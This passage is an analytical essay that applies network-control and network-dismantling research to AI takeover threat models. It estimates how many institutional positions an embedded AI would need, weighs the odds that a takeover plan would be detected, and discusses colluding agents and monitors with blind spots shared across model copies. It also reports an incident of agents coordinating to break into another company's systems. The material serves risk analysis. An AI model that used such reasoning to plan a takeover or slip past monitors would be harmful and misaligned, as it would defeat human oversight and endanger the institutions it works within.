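| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% | about 1,590 |
| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 20.4% | about 7,470 |
| Trust between users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% | about 3,700 |
| Staff of a consulting firm | 46 | 4.3% | 2 |
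| Staff of a manufacturing firm | 77 | 1.3% | 1 |

The number of driver nodes depends mainly on how many incoming and outgoing links each node has. When Liu and colleagues rewired the networks at random but kept those numbers fixed, the share of driver nodes usually changed little. When they rewired the yeast network without keeping them fixed, the share fell from 96.5% to 8.3%.

Dense networks with even degrees need the fewest driver nodes, and sparse networks with uneven degrees need the most. Large hubs therefore make a network hard to steer completely, as well as easy to break by attack.

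Drivers tend not to be hubs, because a hub with many incoming links can usually take its signal from one of its neighbours. A hub with many outgoing links can supply an independent signal to only one of the nodes it points to, so the others, which often have few links, need signals of their own.

This is only a tendency, because a network can have several largest matchings and therefore several minimum sets of driver nodes. *Structure controllability of complex network based on preferential matching* (2013) found that some networks have minimum sets made up mainly of high- or medium-degree nodes, depending on which way the links point.

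### One signal may be enough

*Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) is the most direct challenge to these numbers. The equations above assume that a node left alone keeps its state forever unless the data include a link from the node to itself. Real nodes usually change on their own, because molecules decay and neurons return to their resting activity.

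Adding a drift term to each node is mathematically equivalent to linking the node to itself. No two of these self-links share a start or an end, so they form a matching that covers every node, and N_D falls to 1 for any network. In the star, outer nodes whose states decay at different rates respond differently to the same signal, so a carefully timed signal through the centre can drive them to different values.

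A single signal may still have to enter the network at many nodes. Cowan and colleagues show that it must enter at enough nodes for every other node to be downstream of at least one of them. If a thousand nodes have no incoming links from other nodes, the signal has to enter at a thousand nodes or more. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes driver nodes, which represent independent signals, from driven nodes, which receive them, and notes that the gap between their numbers can be arbitrarily large. The number of driven nodes matters more to someone who has to gain access to nodes.

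The result also depends on nodes drifting at different rates. Liu and Barabási point out that if every node has the same drift, the minimum number of drivers is the same as with no drift. In the star, outer nodes that fade at the same speed stay in proportion, so the centre can't steer them independently.

Cowan and colleagues don't regard control with one signal as practical. They use the result to argue that structural controllability is the wrong test, because nearly every system passes it. They think it is more useful to ask whether a system is so close to uncontrollable that steering it would take excessively large signals.

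They also distinguish reaching a state from staying in it. Holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least as many independent signals as there are quantities. If the centre of the star sends a constant signal, each outer node settles at a level that depends on that signal, the strength of the node's link to the centre and the node's own drift. A single varying signal could bring two outer nodes to any pair of values for a moment but couldn't keep them there.

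### The effort of steering

Researchers measure the effort of control as control energy, the squared strength of the signals added up over time. In a social network, this stands for effort of any kind. Liu and Barabási report that in scale-free networks of N nodes, the energy needed for the hardest changes of state grows like e^N with one driver and like e^(N/N_D) with N_D drivers. Ignoring constants, a network of 100 nodes would need about 10^43 units with one driver, 22,000 with ten and 7 with fifty. Allowing more time reduces the energy, but often only up to a point.

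Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) found in *The paradox of controlling complex networks* that steering a network with the minimum number of driver nodes can require unrealistic amounts of energy, and that a few extra signals at well-chosen nodes greatly reduce it. *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018) shows why placement matters: the energy grows exponentially with the number of links between a driver and the node it steers.

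Computing suitable signals can also fail. *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control* (2013) reports that the success rate of numerical control jumps from zero to nearly one as the number of signals increases, and that more precise arithmetic generally doesn't remove the need for more signals. According to *Networkcontrology* (2015), this failure occurs even in networks of a few hundred nodes when there are few signals.

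Steering is difficult partly because the route to a nearby state can be long. Suppose the second of two nodes keeps a running total of the first node's value. To lower the total slightly when the first node is positive, the controller must drive that node below zero, let the total fall, and then bring the node back up.

These results weaken the case for taking over a large system through one or two positions, even where the minimum number of driver nodes is very small. The linear equations can also make control look harder than it is. In a linear approximation, a parked car can't move sideways, but a person can shift it sideways by driving back and forth while turning the wheel.

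### Steering only what matters

People who want to control a system rarely need to set every node independently. The method of Liu and colleagues implied that controlling a gene network requires control of about 80% of its nodes. Müller and Schuppert (2011) objected in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks* that experimenters had turned one type of cell into another by activating five or fewer genes out of about 30,000.

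Liu and colleagues replied that changing a cell's type means moving it between a few stable states, which is much easier than reaching every possible state. In a star network, controlling the centre alone is enough if the differences between the outer nodes don't matter. They added that known maps of gene regulation leave out most links. If the true number of links were ten times the mapped number, their formula would give a driver share of about 11%.

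Target control means setting the states of a chosen group of nodes and ignoring the rest. *Sufficient Control of Complex Networks* (2023) gives the condition for this. The targets' rows of Kalman's controllability matrix must have a rank equal to the number of targets.

The simplest case is a tree whose links lead away from the driver and whose nodes don't drift. There, one signal can set several targets independently as long as each lies a different number of links from the driver. It can set all five nodes of the chain, but only the centre and one outer node of the star. *Structural Systems Theory* (2020) credits Gao and colleagues with introducing the target problem and solving it for tree-like networks with one signal.

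*Controlling network dynamics* (2020) reports that choosing fewer target nodes can also reduce the energy needed by several orders of magnitude, though the saving depends on which nodes are chosen. It is therefore much more plausible that a few positions could steer one department or one decision than a whole institution.

### Who controls the world's large companies

In ownership networks, control instead means the ability to influence what a company decides. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, started with 43,060 transnational companies in a 2007 database and traced their shareholders and the firms they owned. The resulting network had 600,508 nodes and just over a million ownership links.

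They estimated the control that came with each shareholding in three ways:

- In the linear model, a 10% stake gives 10% of the control.
- In the threshold model, a stake above 50% gives full control, and the other shareholders get none.
- In the relative model, control depends on the size of a stake compared with the others. A 10% holder in a company whose other 90 shareholders own 1% each gets about 53% of the control.

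They then added up the revenue of the companies each shareholder controlled, directly or through other firms. Suppose A owns 60% of B, which has revenue of 100, and B owns 55% of C, which has revenue of 50. Under the threshold model, A controls revenue of 150. Under the linear model, A controls 76.5, with 60 from its stake in B and 16.5 through B's stake in C. Vitali and colleagues also corrected for firms that own shares in each other, since a simple sum would count the same control repeatedly.

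Under the threshold model, 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the revenue of all the transnational companies. They made up 0.61% of the companies and shareholders considered. The other models gave similar numbers, 763 and 648. Nearly 40% of the control belonged to 147 companies in a tightly connected core, whose members owned shares in one another directly or indirectly. Of these companies, 115 were financial firms.

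The main criticism is that financial firms often hold shares as investments, frequently on behalf of clients, and don't try to run the companies. For example, the Depository Trust Company, ranked 39th, keeps securities for other financial firms and passes the votes on to them.

Vitali and colleagues discuss this objection and cite evidence on both sides. One large fund group voted against management on only 33% of governance proposals, while eleven others averaged more than 60%. Investors can also pressure managers in private. The 737 shareholders could therefore influence much revenue, but the network doesn't show how often they did, or whether they wanted the same things. Vitali and colleagues had no evidence on whether the core had ever acted as a bloc.

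The 0.61% can't be compared directly with the 82% of US corporations that Liu and colleagues classed as drivers, because Vitali and colleagues measured influence over companies' decisions, while Liu and colleagues measured what it would take to set every company's state independently. A large investor could press thousands of companies to cut costs without being able to choose a different strategy for each of them.

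### Directing an organisation

The number of drivers a network needs depends heavily on the goal. In an invented organisation of 13 people, a director instructs three managers, each of whom instructs three staff. The largest matching has four links, because only four people give instructions and each can supply only one independent signal. Setting the states of all 13 people therefore takes 13 − 4 = 9 drivers.

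This assumes that a manager sends every subordinate the same signal, differing only in strength, but real managers can tell each person something different. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* models this by giving a state to each link instead of each node. Liu and Barabási explain that the drivers are then mostly nodes with more outgoing than incoming links, and tend to be hubs. In the organisation, the drivers are the director and the three managers.

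| Goal | Positions needed | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Cut everyone off from everyone else | 3 | the managers |
| Push everyone in the same general direction | 1 | the director |
| Set the state of one chosen person | 1 | that person, or someone above them |
| Choose every instruction separately | 4 | the director and managers |
| Bring all 13 people to separately chosen states, if nobody drifts | 9 | the director, two managers and six staff |
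| Keep all 13 at separately chosen states, if everyone drifts | 13 | everyone |

The rows with one position assume that people do what they are told. If a manager ignores the director, the director also loses influence over that manager's three staff. The equations have no term for a person who refuses an order, checks it with a colleague or reports it. It is also easier to choose every instruction than to control how people respond, so even the four people who give all the instructions may not control the organisation.

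## How many positions an embedded AI would need, and which

In the organisation of 13 people, an embedded AI would need between one and thirteen positions, depending on the goal. Writers on AI takeover have argued about how many it would need in society as a whole, usually without saying for what goal. Some think a few well-placed systems would be enough. Others expect the danger to come from very many AI systems, or doubt that organisations will hand over the positions that matter.

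### Numbers, handovers and conquest

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower people through sheer numbers. He imagines the first AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Running such a system takes far less computing power than training it, so its developer could use the training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky argues that copies working together against people could earn money, recruit human allies and secure servers that nobody could shut down, even if none of them were cleverer than a person. His argument relies on AI holding many positions, and he expects people to place the copies throughout the economy themselves.

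*Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants developers to stop before they build AI too powerful to control, gives only its author's views. The author expects people to hand AI the running of power grids and finance because doing so is profitable. In one example, two investment firms use equally good trading systems, but one has a team check every recommendation while the other follows its system blindly. Once the systems reliably beat human traders, the second firm earns more because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Switching AI off would then be very disruptive. The US government faced a similar problem with electricity in 1931, when it considered cutting the nation's power for two minutes to honour Thomas Edison after his death, and dropped the idea after an outcry. The essay supports the fifth premise,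 that an AI system could come to hold the important nodes, but doesn't estimate how many it would need.

The claim that a few positions are enough usually rests on historical examples. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa and through him gained a hold on an empire of millions. By analogy, a capable AI system would need to capture only a few levers of power. Atahualpa kept giving orders from captivity, and people obeyed them, so Pizarro benefited from keeping the hub working. After the Spaniards executed him in 1533, they depended on an existing civil war, disease and thousands of indigenous allies, and an independent Inca state held out until 1572. The case is better evidence that capturing a hub gives leverage than that it gives lasting control.

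TakeoverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, a page on a website about dangerous AI capabilities, describes the scenario closest to the five-premise argument. In this scenario, AI systems in different roles collude until people lose control. The page does not give the number of roles.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI system would rationally attempt a takeover only if it made plans and carried them out, cared about results far enough ahead for a takeover to be worthwhile, and expected to do better by trying than by behaving well. He points out that the choice is much less clear for a system that might fail. Classic arguments about AI risk tend to assume that a takeover would succeed easily and by many routes.

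Among sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy only as fast as organisations can change, with firms trying systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. Other sceptics stress redundancy. For example, a system that took over several hundred commercial satellites could disrupt navigation and communications in many places at once, but most services that use satellites have backups on the ground that could take over within hours or weeks. The system would cause a great deal of disruption and have some leverage while it lasted, but it would gain very little durable control.

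None of these arguments, on either side, uses results from network research.

### From a goal to a number

Network results can turn the dispute into an estimate, in four steps:

1. Choose the system and the goal.
2. Take the node count that matches that goal.
3. Convert nodes into positions.
4. Adjust for guarded hubs, gaps in the attacker's map, and the other side's ability to replace what it loses.

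To break up a network of 10,000 nodes until its largest component holds at most a tenth of them, an attacker would have to remove about 1,070 nodes with one of the best methods, 2,000 by working down a fixed list of the best-connected nodes, or 7,730 at random. These figures are based on the medians of Yang and colleagues.

The third step can change these numbers by a factor of a hundred or more. If every node has its own administrator, 1,070 nodes take 1,070 positions. If stopping a node requires two approvals, they take 2,140. If one account controls a hundred nodes, eleven accounts could be enough, but only if the 1,070 nodes happen to share accounts. If nodes are assigned to accounts without regard to the network's layout, each of the hundred accounts will almost certainly contain a few of the 1,070, so the list of target nodes no longer helps. Taking over accounts is then the same as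 removing nodes at random, and about 78 of the hundred accounts would be needed.

An embedded AI would need more positions if hubs were guarded or its map of the network were incomplete. In Xiao and Xiao's model network, the number needed rose by half when the attack missed only the largest hub. In a large scale-free network, an attacker who finds hubs only by picking random neighbours of random nodes has to remove more than three times as many nodes as one who knows every hub. These increases come from different networks, so multiplying them together would give a falsely precise estimate.

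Repair means that an attacker must also take nodes quickly. If operators restore each lost node after two days, an attacker who takes ten nodes a day never holds more than twenty at once, and holding 1,070 at once would require taking 535 a day. Karnofsky's numbers matter most here because a very large number of copies could act in the same hour, before any repair began, although each would still need access to its node.

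Each additional position also gives someone another chance to notice the plan. To illustrate Carlsmith's comparison, suppose a system values success at 100, continued good behaviour at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. If each position carries an independent 1% risk that someone detects the plan in time, the plan is worthwhile with at most 50 positions. With 1,070, the chance that nobody notices in time is about one in 47,000, so needing that many positions would itself deter the system from trying. This result depends heavily on the risks being independent, which they may not be if copies of one model hold the positions.

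### Why the counts differ so widely

The table compares the number of positions needed to break a typical network with three other counts, from the grid simulations of Hines and colleagues, the supply-chain index of Diem and colleagues, and the steering calculations of Liu and colleagues.

| System | Goal | Nodes needed | Which nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical network of 10,000 nodes | Shrink the largest component to a tenth of the network | about 1,070, all together | a set chosen jointly, often including hubs |
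| Area of a power grid, about 700 nodes | Black out most of the demand in a simulation | 10, all together | those carrying the most power |
| Hungarian economy, 91,595 firms | Affect 23% of output in a model | any one of 32 | firms in or supplying a tightly dependent group |
| Ownership network of 7,253 US companies | Set the state of every company separately | about 5,950, all together | mostly not hubs |

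The first and third rows differ partly because they count different things. An attacker who wants to break the typical network needs every node on a list of 1,070. The 32 Hungarian firms are alternatives to one another, because each would set off nearly the same cascade. Someone who could choose freely would need only one of them, and someone who ended up in positions without choosing them would have 32 chances of getting one.

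The two counts also measure different damage. In the dismantling problem, each removal cuts only the removed node's own links, so the attacker has to cause all the damage directly. In the supply-chain model and the power grid, the first losses cause others. Substitution can limit this spread, since the group of 32 exists only if firms can't manage without certain inputs.

A median is also a poor guide to any particular system. The CoreHD algorithm has a median of 1,070 nodes in 10,000, but its results with a stricter target correspond to 40 for one email network and 3,900 for one citation network. Converting a median share into a number of nodes assumes that the share is the same at every network size, which nobody has shown.

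The benchmark is of little use for studying institutions. Of its 184 real networks, 54 are social and 28 are technological, but only six are economic or financial, and three of those have fewer than a thousand nodes. Yang and colleagues also left out networks whose meaning depends on the direction, weight or timing of their links, or on several layers. Payments, supply contracts and chains of command depend on most of these. Estimating how many positions an embedded AI would need in a given bank or ministry would require a map of that institution, and the people who work there or supervise it are best placed to draw one.

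### Does AI go to the hubs?

The fifth premise depends partly on where organisations put AI. In the United States, large firms use it more. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the first months of 2026, compared with 32% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and under 20% of those with four or fewer. In early May, the share of firms using AI was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% for all firms.

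*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the same agency, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% used AI.

These figures can be compared with the model of degree-biased selection, in which the chance of choosing a node is proportional to its degree raised to the power α, and an α of zero is random failure. Adoption is roughly twice as common at firms more than 60 times as large, which gives an α of about 0.15 if a firm's size stands in for its degree. Gallos and colleagues' equations give a breakdown threshold of 72% at an α of 0.25. If a firm's links grow only with the square root of its size, α would be about 0.3, with a threshold still above 48%. By this rough measure, adoption favours hubs but is much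 closer to random failure than to a targeted attack.

About a fifth of firms used AI, so a scale-free network of this kind would stay connected even if every adopter failed at once. High adoption among the largest firms doesn't change that. In such a network with 10,000 nodes, a node reached by following a link has about 20 further links on average, and the network holds together as long as more than one of them still leads to a working node. If 60% of the nodes failed, with hubs failing at the same rate as the rest, about eight would. Breaking the network would require nearly all the hubs to fail.

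Using AI is also very different from giving it a position with authority. Among adopting firms in the working paper, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%), and IT (41%). IT is probably where an AI system would most often get an administrator's access, and by these figures about 7% of all firms used AI there. Two thirds of adopters used AI only to help people with tasks. But workers sometimes used AI when their firm had not formally adopted it, so a firm's own list of AI systems may be incomplete.

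Even low adoption may matter if an AI needs a position at only one of several nodes. Suppose that the 32 critical Hungarian firms adopted AI independently at the American average rate of 18%. About six of them would use it, and the chance that none did would be 0.2%. If only one adopter in a hundred let an AI system stop production without human approval, the chance that at least one of the 32 had done so would be about 6%. AI could therefore easily be present at a critical firm, but the risk that it could stop production there would depend heavily on its permissions.

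Those permissions are growing. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), Reed, Austria and colleagues describe systems to which the user gives only a goal. The system chooses the means, recruits other AI systems, and can start transactions and make payments itself. A firm that thinks it has filled one position may therefore have filled several. Firms also receive such systems through a chain of companies, in which a developer builds the model and one or more deployers adapt it. Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody in the chain fully understands how the whole system works.

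The adoption figures fit the sceptics' account of the present better than MIRI's. But the essay predicts what competition will do once AI clearly outperforms the people who check it, so the figures don't refute it. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect things to move in that direction. Placing the stronger AI agents at a group's best-connected nodes improved the group's performance on a coordination test by 1.5 points in groups of 8 and by 10.6 in groups of 50. In networks with weak hubs, this placement gave an advantage of 2.2 points with 16 agents and a loss of 2.9 with 32, though the loss may be noise. An organisation that builds a large team of agents around a hub would have a practical reason to put its most capable system there.

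### Overturning a convention from the hubs

Researchers have begun to test what one badly behaved AI agent can do from different positions in a network. These experiments are more relevant to an embedded AI than simulations that remove nodes, because the agents stay connected and keep sending messages.

The largest is *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), by Passaro, Flint and colleagues. In their simulations, 10,000 agents repeatedly meet in pairs, and each says one of two words. A pair succeeds if the words match, and each agent remembers its last five meetings. The agents' behaviour is based on the measured responses of four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. All agents start out agreeing on one word. The researchers then replace some of them with committed agents that always say the other word, and look for the smallest share that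 overturns the convention in at least half of the runs.

In the network with the largest hubs, the result depended heavily on which positions the committed agents held. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the network's degree distribution.

| Place of the committed agents | Median share needed | Agents out of 10,000 | Share of all link ends they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected nodes | 3% | 300 | about 18% |
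| Random nodes | 16% | 1,600 | 16% |
| Least-connected nodes | 35% | 3,500 | about 17% |

The number of committed agents needed varies more than tenfold, but their share of the links hardly varies. If every link is equally likely to be used for the next meeting, the committed agents had to fill about a sixth of the places in all two-person conversations, whatever their positions in the network. They therefore took part in nearly a third of the conversations. A hub can replace many ordinary positions because it takes part in more conversations. An agent with 55 links has nearly 14 meetings for every one that an agent with four links has. If an attacker's effort rose in proportion to the number of conversations it had to control, targeting hubs would save almost no effort, much as hubs lose their advantage in dismantling a network when the effort of removing a node rises with its degree.

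Three hundred hub positions is well below the 1,070 needed to break a typical network of the same size, so changing what a population does can take fewer positions than disconnecting it. However, the game is very simple, the agents have no stake in either word and don't look out for manipulation, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The share needed also varies widely by model. Passaro and colleagues cite earlier work on populations in which every agent could meet every other, where it ranged from 2% to 67%. A human experiment found about 25%.

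### A faulty agent in a small team

Teams of AI agents that divide up a task are much smaller, and in them a single agent can matter. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in such teams and tracked how many agents came to rely on it. They fitted a model in which an agent that holds the claim passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability β per round, and agents drop the claim at a rate δ. The claim starts to spread if

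β × ρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, a measure of how fast a message multiplies as agents keep passing it on.

For the layouts tested, β was between 0.37 and 0.92 and δ was at most 0.025. Agents almost never dropped the claim, so it spread in every layout. In the fitted model, it eventually reached 100% of the agents in a star, 98% where every agent could talk to every other, 92% in a chain, and 82% in a layered team with links within the layers. The starting point also mattered. In one agent framework, an error that began at the hub made the whole team fail. In another, a hub error spread about six times as far as one that began at an ordinary worker agent. A filter that traces where each claim came from stopped the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs without changing the layout.

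Adding agents doesn't necessarily dilute a faulty hub, and a model in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) explains why. Each agent's opinion is a mixture of its first opinion, with weight γ, its current opinion, and its neighbours' opinions. The weight left after γ goes to its own current opinion in proportion α and to the neighbours in proportion 1 − α. Suppose the centre of a star never changes its mind. Each outer agent hears only the centre, so it settles on an opinion in which its own first view has the weight

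γ / (γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)),

and the centre's claim has the rest. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. With γ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the table gives the weight that a faulty agent's claim ends up with in the opinion of each honest outer agent.

| Place of the faulty agent | Group of 4 | Group of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the star | 54% | 54% |
| Edge of the star | 12% | 6% |

Enlarging the group halves the influence of a faulty agent at the edge but does not change the influence of one at the centre. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* likewise reports that going from four agents to eight does not fully make up for a bad agent at the hub.

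Other experiments are more encouraging. A classical result in computer science is that a group of machines can agree reliably only if fewer than a third of them misbehave. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of language-model agents often tolerated more than that, and stayed fairly reliable even with faulty agents in central places. The layout still mattered, since on one safety benchmark a star with faulty agents only at its edge scored 94%, while a group in which everyone talked to everyone scored 74%. *ResMAS* (2026) found that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links, and that a hierarchy did better than a centralised layout with the same number of agents and the same instructions.

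These results conflict less than they seem to, because links carry corrections as well as errors. Which spreads more depends on whether the agents check what they receive. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) planted information in teams of agents and measured how much survived as they passed it on. When agents could send the information directly to those who needed it, 96–100% survived. In a branching layout that needed several handovers, 78% survived, and in one where several chains merged, only 50% did. A long chain therefore gives some protection against a faulty agent at its far end, but it also loses useful information, including warnings.

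Warnings may fail to spread even where the links exist. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) describes teams in which some agents recognised an ethical problem but the rest never acted on it. In one software task, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for the ranking system to approve it. The paper classes this failure as deference. When asked to build a news recommender, 30 of 50 single agents added hard-coded safeguards to a language model, while 37 of 50 teams relied on the language model alone. Well-behaved neighbours are therefore not a dependable safeguard against a misbehaving agent.

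Agents can also form links that nobody designed. Passaro and colleagues note that in July 2026 a large group of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated through messages and files and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Nodes that misbehave while connected

The breakdown threshold is calculated for nodes that go silent when they are lost. Some of the usual protections work differently for an embedded AI that is "failing on", Doyle and colleagues' phrase for a component that keeps running but misbehaves. A spare link keeps a network connected after a node is removed, but it also gives a misbehaving node another route for its messages. A backup that starts when a service stops will not start if the service keeps running and gives wrong answers.

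Economists have modelled one such case. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, study errors that AI systems introduce into public knowledge and that people then repeat to one another. For a fixed rate of AI error, the errors already in circulation grow if

(1 − δ)(1 − μ)α > 1,

where δ is the share that people check and discard in each period, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, and α measures how strongly people's conversations magnify an error. With α = 1.5 and μ = 0.2, errors grow by 8% a period if people discard a tenth of them and shrink by 4% if they discard a fifth. The model also predicts that in networks with a tight core and a loose periphery, a few influential nodes account for most of the amplification. It has not been fitted to data, but it implies that a modest increase in checking can matter more than the number of faulty nodes.

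### Copies that act alike

The calculations for random failure treat each node's failure as independent of the others, which is doubtful when many nodes run the same model. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of a serious error each day. If their errors are independent, there will be about ten a day, and a day with a hundred is practically impossible. If all the errors come from a single flaw that one event triggers in every copy, the average is still ten a day, but all the agents fail together on one day in a hundred, no matter how many there are.

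Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, prove a general version of this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. When many agents share one model, part of the risk remains no matter how many agents there are. A firm with two suppliers has less protection than it thinks if both let the same model run their production. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it shows that this remaining risk exists under its assumptions, but not how large it is.

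A shared model would need a very large market share to break a network. If one model ran 30% of the nodes and every copy stopped at once, the effect would be close to a random loss of 30%, and the median network in the benchmark survives until about 77%. Networks that depend on each other are weaker: the coupled pair of random networks with an average degree of 4 collapses when about 39% of the nodes in one of them fail. Simultaneous failure also leaves no time for repair, and it could overload the remaining nodes long before the network fragmented.

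Shared models also change the odds of detection. If a thousand copies faced the same monitor, and the monitor either had a blind spot for their behaviour or didn't, a plan that escaped notice once would probably escape everywhere. The chance of success could then be close to 99% instead of one in 47,000. But sharing a model also helps defenders, because investigators who catch one copy have reason to suspect all the others, and the developer may be able to withdraw the model everywhere. Copies in different firms also see different information, so they would need a common trigger, messages between them, or a strong tendency to reach the same conclusion separately to act alike on a harmful plan.

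In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attack spreads widely only if the links between agents pass a percolation threshold, much like the condition for a large component. Dividing the agents into separate groups can keep it from spreading, but this technical separation isn't enough if a compromised agent can also persuade others to cooperate. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that for irreversible actions, only prevention reduces the worst-case risk. That follows largely from their assumption that a reviewer can't intercept such an action in time. The assumption fails where a person has to approve the action first, and that approval is itself a form of prevention.

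The most consequential positions may therefore be outside the institution. A model's developer, or a deployer that adapts it for many clients, is a hub in the network that supplies AI, even if it has few links in the networks where its customers trade, lend or send electricity. Someone who could change the model or its standing instructions there would affect every copy at once, without needing a separate position at each customer. Their influence would still depend on what each customer allowed its copy to do.
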